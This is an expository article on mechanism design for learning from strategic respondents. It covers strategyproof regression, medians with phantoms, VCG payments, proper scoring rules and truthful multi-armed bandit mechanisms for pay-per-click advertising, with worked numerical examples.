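# Mechanism Design for Learning from People's Answers

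## The problem and the tools of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to design rules for joint decisions when participants hold private information and may gain by misstating it. Its classic subjects are auctions, votes and the funding of public works. In the 2000s researchers began to apply it to machine learning, because a learning algorithm also turns many people's answers into one decision, namely the model it fits. If the people who answer care about that model, or about what they earn for answering, the algorithm gives them incentives, even if its designer didn't intend it to.

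The smallest example comes from *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010). A designer represents two people with a single number, the mean of their reports. The first person's true value is 2 and the second person's is 0. If both are honest, the mean is 1, which is 1 away from each person's true value. If the first person reports 4 instead, the mean is 2, which matches his true value but is 2 away from hers. She can respond by reporting −4, which brings the mean to 0. He would then have to report 8 to bring it back to 2, and no pair of reports satisfies them both.

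The general problem has the same parts. Each *respondent* (a person who supplies answers and has a stake in the result) knows something the designer does not. Each sends a *report*, which may not match what they know. A *learning rule* maps all the reports to a fitted model, and how well each respondent fares depends on the model, a payment, or both. In the version that Dekel and colleagues study, respondents have their own views of the correct output for each input and of which inputs matter. A loss function, such as absolute or squared error, penalises each prediction by its distance from the output the respondent thinks correct. The designer wants a model with a low average loss across respondents but cannot observe those losses. So the designer draws some inputs, asks respondents to label them, and picks the model with the smallest average loss on the reported labels. This is *empirical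 risk minimisation*. Taking the mean is the simplest case, with squared error as the loss and a constant as the model.

Statistical guarantees for such procedures assume that the labels are truthful. Dekel and colleagues point out that if everyone may be lying at once, the learning problem itself is ill-defined. They also assume that respondents know exactly how the algorithm works. Few real respondents do, but the assumption is cautious, because a rule that gives a fully informed person no reason to lie gives an ill-informed person no good reason to lie either.

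### What respondents want

Some respondents want a good prediction for themselves and do not care what the model predicts elsewhere. The standard example is the fashion chain Zara, which uses regression to forecast each store's weekly demand from past sales and store managers' requests. The managers' pay depends largely on their own stores' sales. When they suspected that the warehouse would run short of a popular item, they often asked for more than they needed.

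Other respondents have preferences about the model's overall behavior. Dekel and colleagues imagine raters who score web pages to train a search engine. Most engines put the car maker first for the query "Jaguar". An animal lover who knows this may give the car maker's site an absurdly low score to lift the pages about the cat, and a car enthusiast may respond with an absurdly high one. People who compare a language model's responses during training are in a similar position. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats them as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their ratings, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that they may be inattentive or ideologically motivated.

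Many respondents weigh their payment against the burden of answering and do not care about the model at all. One burden is effort. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) considers respondents who can avoid it by submitting a random label without looking. Another is the loss of privacy that comes with answering accurately.

People may also misreport to gain influence. A forecaster who wants the designer to rely on her more next time will shade her forecasts towards whatever raises her standing. Others choose their answers to affect how someone will treat them later. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, cite an example from earlier work, in which survey respondents avoid looking like outliers because the results may later affect their economic situation. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*,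 gives the more direct example of internet customers who misreport their connection quality to collect compensation.

These motives mix in practice, but distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies. A better loss function does nothing about laziness, and a small fee for careful work will not stop a manager from misreporting when their salary depends on having the stock.

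### Errors, sabotage and gaming a finished model

Chen and colleagues place strategic misreporting between random noise and sabotage. Random noise comes from honest errors unrelated to incentives, such as misreading a query. With enough raters, these errors tend to cancel out, provided they do not all err in the same direction. A saboteur wants the model to fail, so the designer can only limit the damage. Strategic respondents lie only when they gain from it, so a designer who removes the gain can hope for clean data. Chen and colleagues think treating respondents as saboteurs is often too pessimistic, though they grant that the advantage of their own approach depends on identifying the respondents' motives correctly.

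Gaming a finished model is a separate problem, studied in a large literature on *strategic classification*. A loan applicant who learns a bank's scoring formula and rearranges his accounts to pass is changing the features on which the model judges him, not answering a question falsely. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) distinguishes the two problems by timing. In strategic classification, people adapt to a fixed decision rule, whereas a strategic reporter controls what the learner sees beforehand and anticipates how the learner will interpret it. The two problems overlap somewhat, since *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of strategic classification, includes algorithms under which people do best to present their features unaltered.

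### Mechanisms and degrees of honesty

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The messages can be anything, including bids, gestures or several rounds of haggling. In a *direct* mechanism, each participant's message is a claim about their own private information, such as "my value is 2".

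By the *revelation principle*, a designer loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms in which honesty is each person's best choice. Nisan gives a short proof in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Suppose each participant in a complicated mechanism has a best strategy, and these strategies lead to the outcome the designer wants. The designer can then build a new mechanism that asks people for their private information and plays those strategies for them. Lying to the new mechanism only makes it play the wrong strategy for the liar. For example, in an auction where the price climbs and bidders drop out, a bidder's best plan is to stay in until the price reaches their value. The direct version asks each bidder for their value and drops out for them when the price reaches it.

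The revelation principle is most useful for proving that something cannot be done. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives the example of a piano sale. If the seller and buyer each name a price and split the difference, the seller overstates her value and the buyer understates his. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4, so some worthwhile sales do not happen. No honest direct mechanism makes every worthwhile sale happen if taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade, so by the revelation principle no other mechanism does either. However, a mechanism may have several equilibria, and people may settle into a worse one than the designer intended.

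"Honesty is the best choice" has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest one commonly required for a respondent acting alone is that the rule be *strategyproof*, meaning that no respondent can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win, but taking the mean of the reports is not. People seem to notice whether a rule is strategyproof. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, than under a strategyproof alternative.

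Several variants recur in the literature:

- A rule is *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. The two-option majority vote passes this test as well, because a coalition that changes the result must include someone who preferred the old one and voted against it.
- It is *approximately strategyproof* if no respondent can gain more than a stated small amount. Take the mean of 1,000 reports on a scale from 0 to 10. One person can shift it by at most 0.01, so a lie brings the result at most 0.01 closer to what they want.
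- A rule that uses chance may be strategyproof *in expectation*: a lie might pay off for some outcomes of the lottery, but not on average. Here it matters how people feel about large misses. A lottery that keeps people honest when they count absolute error may fail when they count squared error.
- A *truthful equilibrium* asks only that honesty be best provided the others are honest. Pay two people whenever their labels for a picture agree, and each does well to be honest if the other is. But if one of them writes "horse" under every picture, the other should write "horse" too.

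### Votes, single peaks and payments

It is hard to design a voting rule under which voters never gain by misreporting their preferences. Somebody who ranks three candidates *a*, *b*, *c* and knows that *a* has no chance may do better to vote for *b*. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, applies when at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking of them, and the rule leaves nothing to chance. It shows that the only strategyproof rules are then dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

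Nisan derives the theorem from an older one by Kenneth Arrow about rules that rank all the options instead of picking a winner. Arrow proved that such a rule is a dictatorship if it respects unanimity and orders each pair using only the voters' views on that pair. Nisan shows how to build a ranking rule from any strategyproof rule for picking a winner. To compare *a* with *b*, Nisan moves both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and checks which one wins. Because the original rule is strategyproof, these comparisons produce a consistent ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. The ranking rule is therefore a dictatorship, and so is the original rule.

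The theorem applies to a learning rule that chooses among three or more models if respondents may rank the models in any order. Usually the possible rankings are restricted, which offers one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. For example, preferences are *single-peaked* when a person has one ideal value and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who wants the office at 20 degrees prefers 21 to 23 and 19 to 15, but may rank 19 and 21 either way. This restriction rules out enough rankings for non-dictatorial strategyproof rules to exist, and the median is the best known of them.

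Money is another way out. In William Vickrey's second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, to borrow the numbers in Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, the winner pays 4. Raising his bid would change nothing, and lowering it would change nothing either until it cost him an item worth more to him than its price. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to any decision where people can put a money value on the outcomes, hence the name *VCG*. The designer picks the outcome *a* with the greatest total reported value and charges respondent *i*

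pᵢ = max over b of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a),

where vⱼ(b) is the value that respondent *j* reports for outcome *b*. The first term is the most the others could have had if *i* did not count, and the second is what they actually get. So each person pays for the harm their report does to everyone else.

This makes honesty best because *i*'s own value minus the payment equals the total value of the chosen outcome to everybody, minus a term that *i*'s report cannot affect. Respondent *i* therefore wants the designer to maximise the true total, and reporting the truth achieves this. The formula also works for losses. On the two-person average with squared error, it would charge the first person 1 for an honest report of 2 and 4 for a false report of 4, so the false report would raise his combined loss and payment from 2 to 4.

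VCG has well-known weaknesses. Suppose the government builds a bridge that costs 10 if the citizens' reported values add up to more than that. Two citizens who value it at 6 and 7 pay 3 and 4, so the government is 3 short. If two citizens instead value it at only 4 each, honest reports add up to 8 and the bridge isn't built. But if both claim 11, either report alone is enough to get the bridge built, so neither citizen pays anything. VCG is thus strategyproof but not group strategyproof. One person who can pose as two may be able to do the same alone. The designer must also find the best outcome exactly, which can be computationally infeasible, and must be able to charge people.

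### Paying for forecasts

The remaining tool suits respondents who care about their pay and report a probability. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster based on her forecast and the outcome, so that her expected payment is highest when she reports what she believes. It is *strictly* proper if every other report gives her a lower expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to 1968 and the idea to at least 1952. They write the score as a reward. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats it as a penalty to minimize, which only changes the sign.

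Take the quadratic rule. A forecaster believes that it will rain with probability p and announces q. The designer pays her 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it does not. Her expected payment is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes when q = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.79 if she reports 0.7 and 0.75 if she reports 0.9. The logarithmic rule, which pays a constant plus the logarithm of the probability she assigned to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Faltings shows that under this rule, the amount she expects to lose by reporting falsely is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and her report. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative.

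Some penalties that look sensible don't encourage honest forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives absolute error as an example. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

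Squared error gives the forecaster a reason to be honest, although it gave the first person in the two-person average a reason to lie. The forecaster cannot change the weather, so her report affects only her pay, whereas the first person's report changed the average he cared about. If the forecaster also has a stake in what people do with the forecast, a scoring rule does not ensure honesty unless the payment is large enough to outweigh that stake.

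It also requires that the truth eventually become known, but for most labels and ratings it never does, or finding out costs too much. Honesty also doesn't imply effort. The Stanford chapter reports on a peer-grading scheme in which students could earn 96% for accuracy by giving every paper 80%.

### Why honesty is not enough

An easy way to make a learning rule strategyproof is to ignore the reports. A rule that always returns 0 gives nobody a reason to lie, alone or in a coalition, but it also learns nothing. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use rules like this to illustrate that accuracy has to be judged together with honesty.

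Rules are usually judged by their *approximation ratio*, which is the worst-case ratio of a rule's loss to the smallest possible loss on the true data. Huang and colleagues call this the price of strategyproofness when the rule is strategyproof. The constant rule has no finite ratio. If both people's true value is 5, the smallest possible loss is zero, but the constant rule's loss is positive.

Dictatorship, in which the designer always returns the first person's report, does better but still does poorly. If the first person's true value is 2 and the second's is 0, the answer is 2 and the total squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. The mean of the true values would give a total of 2, so the ratio is 2. With n people the ratio can be as high as n, which happens when the dictator is the one outlier and everyone else agrees.

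The mean achieves the best possible ratio, exactly 1, but only if people report truthfully. When the first person reports 4, the mean is 2, which is the same result as under the dictatorship and has the same loss of 4.

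## How learning changes an auction: pay-per-click advertising

Ann and Bob both want the same painting, which is worth 10 to her and 7 to him. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if both bid honestly, Ann gets the painting for 7. Bob could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for a painting worth 7 to him. Ann's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bob's bid sets her price at 7, and by bidding her true value she buys exactly when the painting is worth the price to her. If the winner paid her own bid instead, Ann would want to bid just above 7, so she would have to guess Bob's value.

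### Where a learner differs from an auctioneer

Only Ann gets the painting, but a fitted model usually serves everyone. A report to a learner is therefore like a vote, because it affects an outcome that all the respondents share. The limits on strategyproof voting rules also apply to such reports.

VCG payments extend the second-price idea to shared outcomes, but often the designer cannot use money. A fashion chain, for example, is unlikely to bill its store managers for their influence on a demand forecast. Without payments, the designer can change only the learning rule, and a rule that encourages honest answers is usually less accurate. The painting auction avoids this kind of loss because the painting goes to the person who values it most, and the 7 is only a transfer from the buyer to the seller.

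The loss function, which determines how far one report can move the model, also has no counterpart in an auction. Suppose five people report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The constant that minimizes squared error is the mean, 4, and the one that minimizes absolute error is the median, 3. If the last person reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 22 while the median stays at 3. The choice of loss function therefore affects people's incentives, even though statisticians make it for other reasons.

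The designer wants accuracy on new cases, and respondents may care about those cases too. Even if a rule gives respondents no reason to lie about the sample, they can still have a small incentive to lie, because doing so may improve the model for them on cases that the sample represents badly. Some learning algorithms therefore guarantee only approximate honesty, and the approximation improves as the sample grows.

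People may also report facts or beliefs instead of values. The second-price argument relies on Ann caring who gets the painting, so it does not help with someone who labels pictures only for the pay. However, the designer can check a label against other people's labels for the same picture, or a forecast against what happened, while the auctioneer has no such check on a bid.

Finally, a learner may use today's answers to decide how to treat people tomorrow. Someone can then lose a little by lying now and gain more over many later rounds, so payments that would keep people honest in any single round may not keep them honest over the whole sequence.

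Pay-per-click advertising has this last difficulty but few of the others. Advertisers have private values, like bidders in an ordinary auction, and the auctioneer can charge them. This setting therefore shows fairly clearly how learning affects a mechanism that otherwise works.

### Selling clicks at an unknown rate

A search company auctions the advertising space beside its results and charges an advertiser only when a user clicks. Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues (2014), in *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities*, put US revenue from these auctions at about $6 billion for the first half of 2010. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to them. The company needs to know that value and the *click-through rate*, the probability that a user who sees the ad will click on it.

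If the company knows how often users click on each ad, the second-price idea still works. Suppose Ann values a click at 10 and Bob at 7, but users click on her ad 1% of the time and on his 2% of the time. Showing her ad is worth 0.10 on average and showing his is worth 0.14, so Bob should win. He pays 5 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched Ann, because 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. This price does not depend on his own bid.

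Usually the company has to learn the rates by showing the ads, and each time it learns only about the ad it shows. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which takes its name from a gambler choosing among slot machines. The company must divide its rounds between exploration, which improves its estimates, and exploitation, which uses them. Its *regret* is the total value it loses compared with always showing the best ad. Good algorithms explore and exploit at the same time. The *upper confidence bound* method (UCB), for example, adds a bonus to the estimate for each ad that users have rarely seen, then shows the ad with the highest total.

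*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies the case where the ads belong to people who bid strategically. Each advertiser bids once, the company fills a single slot for T rounds, and everyone pays at the end. The mechanism must make honest bidding best for each advertiser, whatever the others bid and whichever ads users would have clicked on. An advertiser then needs no beliefs about click rates and never regrets having been honest.

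If an auction runs UCB on bids multiplied by estimated click rates and charges a second price in each round, an advertiser can sometimes gain a click by bidding less. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) gives a two-round example. Suppose that no user would click on either ad in the first round, but a user would click on either one in the second. Ann bids more than Bob and wins the first round. Nobody clicks, so her estimated rate falls and the company shows Bob's ad in the second round. If she had bid less than Bob, the company would have shown his ad first and hers second, and she would have received the click.

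### Why the price depends on unseen clicks

A theorem by Roger Myerson, which Archer and Tardos later generalised, determines what a truthful price must be. Let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser gets by bidding x, with everything else held fixed. Truthful payments exist only if C never falls as the bid rises, a condition that the two-round example violates. If a bid of zero costs nothing, an advertiser who bids b must pay

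P(b) = b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx.

Suppose Ann would get no clicks with a bid below 4, 30 clicks with a bid between 4 and 8, and 50 clicks with a higher bid. If she bids 10, her payment under the formula is 10 × 50 − (30 × 4 + 50 × 2) = 280. That is 4 each for the first 30 clicks and 8 each for the other 20. So for each click she pays the lowest bid that would have won it, just as she paid 7 for the painting.

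The formula uses the number of clicks the advertiser would have received at every bid below the actual one. For the painting, the auctioneer can work out whether a lower bid would have won by looking at the other bid. In a learning auction, this may be impossible. For example, suppose Ann bids 10.

1. In round 5 the company shows Ann's ad. With any bid between 7 and 9, she would have lost that round to Bob.
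2. If the user had then clicked on Bob's ad, his estimated rate would have risen and he would have won round 9 as well. If not, Ann would have won round 9 and received a click.
3. For bids between 7 and 9, Ann's number of clicks is therefore one higher if the user in round 5 would have ignored Bob's ad. This adds 2 to the integral and takes 2 off the correct payment.
4. The user in round 5 never saw Bob's ad. The company has the same records in both cases, so it must charge Ann the same amount, which is wrong in at least one of them.

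Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that, with two advertisers, every deterministic truthful mechanism must separate exploration from exploitation. If a click in some round can affect which ad the company shows later, the bids must not affect which ad it shows in that round. The proof assumes some mild conditions, such as that converting all bids to another currency does not change the winner.

With three or more advertisers, the result is a little weaker. If a round influences an advertiser's later chances, she must not be able to change who gets that round by raising her bid. The proof of the same lower bound on regret also assumes that one advertiser's bid cannot transfer a round between two others. The paper leaves open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

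### What separation costs

The simplest mechanism that satisfies the theorem explores first and then commits. The company shows each ad a fixed number of times for free. It then scores each advertiser by multiplying their clicks by their bid, and gives all the remaining rounds to the advertiser with the highest score. For each later click, the winner pays the runner-up's score divided by the number of clicks the winner received during exploration.

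With a million rounds and two advertisers, the formula in the paper gives each ad about 15,000 free rounds. If users click on Ann's ad 150 times and Bob's 300 times in those rounds, honest bids give scores of 1,500 and 2,100. Bob gets the remaining 970,000 rounds at 5 per click. Neither bid can influence the free rounds, and afterwards each advertiser faces a fixed price, so the argument from the painting auction still applies. But the company must ignore what it could learn from the remaining 970,000 rounds.

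A rough calculation shows how much this costs. Let the highest possible value of a click be 1, and ignore constants and logarithms. After N rounds of exploration, the estimates are off by about 1/√N, so the company may lose about T/√N over the remaining rounds, on top of up to N during exploration. For a million rounds:

| Exploration rounds | Loss while exploring | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
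| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |

The best balance is at N = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. Without incentive problems, the best bandit algorithms achieve order T^(1/2), or 1,000. These are worst-case growth rates, not forecasts for a particular auction, but the gap grows from a factor of 10 at a million rounds to a factor of 100 at a trillion.

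Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that no deterministic mechanism that separates the two phases can beat T^(2/3). Their proof compares two kinds of cases. In one, all the bids are equal and one ad has a slightly higher click rate, so the company must explore a lot to find it. In the other, the click rates are equal and one advertiser bids twice as much as the rest, so exploring the other ads is a waste. A separated mechanism must explore the same way in both cases, while an ordinary algorithm can adjust its exploration to the bids.

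The difference is even larger when one ad is clearly better than the others. The regret of ordinary algorithms then grows only with the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million rounds, while the regret of separated mechanisms still grows as a power of T. Devanur and Kakade independently found the T^(2/3) rate for lost revenue rather than lost value.

### Requiring honesty only on average

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins use randomisation to remove the gap. They show how to turn any allocation rule in which higher bids never reduce an advertiser's clicks into a mechanism that is truthful in expectation. Usually the company runs the rule on the actual bids and charges each advertiser their full bid for every click. With a small probability μ, independently for each advertiser, it replaces their bid with a random lower one before running the rule, then gives them a refund scaled up by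 1/μ. These replacements let the company observe how many clicks a lower bid brings, and the average refund equals the integral in the price formula.

If μ = 1% and Ann bids 10 per click and gets 100 clicks, she normally pays 1,000. If the company has lowered her bid and she still gets 100 clicks, it pays her 99,000 instead. She never pays more than her bid for a click, so the company bears the risk of very large payments.

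This brings regret back to order T^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. One version is truthful on average over the company's random draws, for every sequence of clicks. A weaker version is truthful only when also averaged over the clicks, so an advertiser may wish afterwards that she had bid differently. The stronger version uses a new deterministic allocation rule that has low regret and never penalises a higher bid. This confirms that good learning rules need not penalise high bids, and that deterministic mechanisms do badly because they lack information about unseen clicks.

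The T^(1/2) guarantee uses μ = 1/T. With a million rounds, Ann would have a one-in-a-million chance of a refund that could be a million times the value of her clicks. An advertiser who ignores such small chances expects to pay her own bid, so she has a strong incentive to bid less. A larger μ makes the refunds smaller but distorts the allocation more often. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general conversion of this kind achieves a better worst-case trade-off.

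### Allowing small gains or small losses

Another option is to let advertisers gain a little by lying. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that repeatedly buys services from suppliers with private costs. The mechanism explores briefly without using the bids, then freezes its price estimates but keeps learning which supplier to choose. Regret over T rounds is of order T^(1/2). If the best choice is clear enough in each situation, the average gain from lying is at most of order T^(−1/4) per round, or about 0.03 for a million rounds.

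In the paper's simulation with three suppliers and a million rounds, this mechanism had a regret of 528, against 5,235 for a fully truthful one that explores first and then commits. When the simulation included a search for profitable false bids, regret rose only to 531. With 50,000 rounds it rose from 370 to 805, although that average is very noisy. The paper also proves that a mechanism with fixed price estimates cannot have regret of order T^(1/2) without allowing a total gain from lying of order T^(3/4) in the worst case. The mechanism in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) is also only approximately truthful, but its regret is of order T^(2/3).

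Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins are wary of approximate truthfulness because people may lie even when the gains are small, and someone who expects others to lie may gain more by lying too. They accept this weaker guarantee where people would lie only for a substantial gain.

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) keeps full truthfulness but changes how loss is measured. The company chooses a tolerance Δ and counts no regret for showing an ad whose value is within Δ of the best. The remaining regret grows only with the logarithm of T. With two advertisers, a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 22,000 rounds of exploration. An ad just under 0.1 worse than the best could then win all the other rounds. The loss would be almost 100,000 by the usual measure, but none of it would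 count. With Δ = 0.01, the formula requires more than two million rounds of exploration, when there are only a million rounds in total. The method therefore suits companies that are indifferent to small differences or know that the best ad is well ahead.

### More slots and other markets

Most search pages have several advertising slots, which makes the missing information harder to avoid. A lower bid might have moved an ad down the page, and the company cannot tell whether the same user would have clicked on it there. Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2018), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, find that if click rates can vary in any way between ads and slots, the regret of truthful mechanisms grows in proportion to T, so in the worst case the average loss per round never shrinks.

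Gatti and colleagues get better results by assuming that a click rate is the product of the ad's quality and the slot's prominence. If the company knows the prominences and has to learn only the qualities, a fully truthful mechanism achieves regret of order T^(2/3). If it has to learn the prominences too, a fully truthful mechanism again has regret proportional to T, but one that is truthful in expectation can achieve regret of order T^(2/3).

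The same design problem now arises in the market for language models. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform that sends users' queries to competing providers. Each provider bids its estimated cost per query, and the platform learns from graded answers which providers are good enough. In exploration rounds, the platform considers the providers that seem good enough, picks at random among those it has tried least, and pays a fixed maximum price. In other rounds, it favours low bids, with a bonus for providers it has tried less often, and the winner's payment depends on the other bids, not its own.

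The platform keeps learning in rounds that the bids decide, which the separation theorem rules out for fully truthful deterministic mechanisms, so it guarantees only that honest bidding is an equilibrium. In the paper's example, two providers are equally good, but one charges $0.06 per token at a cost of $0.01 and the other charges $0.07 at a cost of $0.04. Competition could bring the user's price down to $0.04, the second provider's cost. But in the paper's experiments with Llama and Qwen models, users could also pay more than under fixed prices when one provider was much cheaper to run than its nearest qualified rival.

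## Fitting one curve when each person supplies one point

Suppose a retail chain knows each store's floor area and asks each manager for one number, the quantity of stock the store needs. The chain cannot charge the managers. It fits a line to these points and sends each store the quantity the line gives for its area. A store loses sales if it gets too little stock and has leftovers if it gets too much, so each manager wants the line to pass close to their own true number.

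Dekel and colleagues study this setting, as do Chen and colleagues. The *features* (inputs such as floor area) are public. Each respondent privately knows one number and cares only about the fitted value at their own point. Dekel and colleagues give the example of routers that share out messages. Each router's owner earns more from more traffic but does not want an overload, so the owner wants an allocation close to the router's true capacity.

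### The median and its variants

The simplest case is a chain that sends every store the same quantity. Suppose five stores need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so the mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the chain uses the mean of the reports, the manager whose store needs 10 can get it by reporting 40.

If the chain uses the median, this manager can only lower the result, by reporting less than 3, and the manager who needs 1 can only raise it, by reporting more than 3. Coalitions do no better, because the median rises above 3 only if at least three reports are above 3. One of the managers who need 3 or less would have to join in, and that manager would lose. The median is therefore group strategyproof.

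If the other four managers report 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the fifth reports *y*, the median is *y* when *y* lies between 2 and 3. It is 2 when *y* is lower and 3 when *y* is higher. The fifth manager can therefore get any value from 2 to 3, and an honest report always produces the one closest to the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that every strategyproof regression rule similarly sets each respondent's fitted value to the median of their report *y* and two bounds, ℓ and *h*. These bounds depend on the features and the other people's reports but not on *y*, and either may be infinite. The mean in this example is 2 + *y*/5, which has no such bounds, so the fifth manager can get any value.

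With an even number of reports, the usual practice of averaging the two middle values again lets people gain by misreporting. If the stores need 1, 2, 4 and 6, the average of the middle two is 3, and the manager who needs 4 can get it by reporting 6. The designer has to pick one of the middle values by a fixed rule, such as always taking the lower one.

The median belongs to a larger family, which Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified. The designer adds some fixed numbers to the reports, often called *phantoms*, and takes the median of the whole collection. Phantoms behave like extra respondents who never change their answers, so they give nobody a new reason to lie. With five respondents and a scale from 0 to 10, four phantoms can produce quite different rules:

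| Phantoms | Result for 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 3 | Returns the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Returns the smallest report |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Stays at 5 unless every report is on the same side of 5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | Returns the mean whenever all the reports are 0 or 10 |

Moulin assumes that preferences are single-peaked and that people report only their ideal value. He proves that medians with phantoms are then the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pick a result when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. For *n* respondents, such rules need at most *n* − 1 phantoms. Allowing *n* + 1 phantoms adds rules that ignore the reports. For example, with five respondents and six phantoms at 5, the median is always 5.

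*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains why the family is so limited. If a rule is strategyproof, a report already below the result can drop to the bottom of the scale without changing the result, and one above it can rise to the top. Otherwise somebody could gain by exaggerating or by holding back. So the rule depends only on what it returns when every report is at one end of the scale or the other, and those values are the phantoms. In the last row of the table, the result is 2 if one person reports 10 and the rest report 0, 4 if two people report 10, and so on. Jennings and colleagues show that this evenly spaced version is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way.

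### Absolute error for lines and other curves

The median is the constant fit with the smallest total absolute error, so a natural way to fit a line is to minimize total absolute error too. Suppose the five stores, with needs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, have floor areas of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively.

Least squares gives the line *y* = 2*x* − 2, which allocates 8 to the largest store. Its manager can raise this to 10 by reporting 13⅓. The fourth store, which needs 4, then gets 7⅓ instead of 6. The line with the smallest total absolute error is *y* = *x*, which fits four stores exactly and allocates 5 to the largest. This line does not change if the manager reports 13⅓ or 100.

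Dekel and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The designer chooses from a *convex* class of curves, meaning that any weighted average of two curves in the class is also in the class. Straight lines form such a class, as do polynomials up to a given degree. The designer picks the curve with the smallest total absolute error on the reports and breaks ties by minimising a fixed, strictly convex measure of size. This always selects a single curve. The rule is group strategyproof, and nobody gains by refusing to answer. For linear models, standard linear and quadratic programming can find the fit.

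The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a group of managers lie, the curve changes, and none of them ends up worse off. Let A be the curve when they report honestly and B the curve when they lie, with everyone else's reports the same.

1. Each liar might as well report exactly the value that B gives their store. B then fits that report perfectly, so the designer still chooses B.
2. Now move A a very small step towards B. No liar is worse off under B, so at each liar's store the step either changes nothing or moves the curve towards the true number. It moves the curve towards the false report by the same amount.
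3. Absolute error falls by one unit for every unit of movement, however far away the report is. The step therefore changes the total error on the false reports by exactly as much as it changes the total error on the honest ones.
4. A has the smallest total error on the honest reports, so the step cannot reduce that total. It cannot reduce the total on the false reports either.
5. Total absolute error is convex, so if a small step towards B does not help, going all the way does not help. A fits the false reports as well as B does.
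6. A and B can now differ only through the tie-break. But the tie-break applies the same measure to both sets of reports and has a single winner, so A and B are the same curve. This contradicts the assumption that the curve changed.

So whenever a lie changes the curve, at least one liar must end up worse off. The argument also works for people who mind errors in one direction more than in the other, such as a router's owner who prefers spare capacity to an overload. Step 2 requires the curve to start moving towards the true number, but B can end up any distance past it.

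### Why the loss function matters

Step 3 fails for squared error. Moving the curve slightly towards a report reduces its squared error by about twice the distance between them times the movement, so a distant report pulls harder than a near one. The manager of the largest store uses this when she reports 13⅓. With absolute error, every report pulls the curve towards itself equally hard, so she is already pulling the line upwards as hard as she can when she reports 10.

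A loss that grows more slowly than absolute error creates the opposite incentive. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which four people have true values of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the designer picks the constant that minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors. Honest reports lead to a result of 2. If the person whose true value is 6 reports 4, the result becomes 4, which is closer to her true value. She gains by moving her report closer to the others because, under this loss, nearby reports affect the result more than distant ones.

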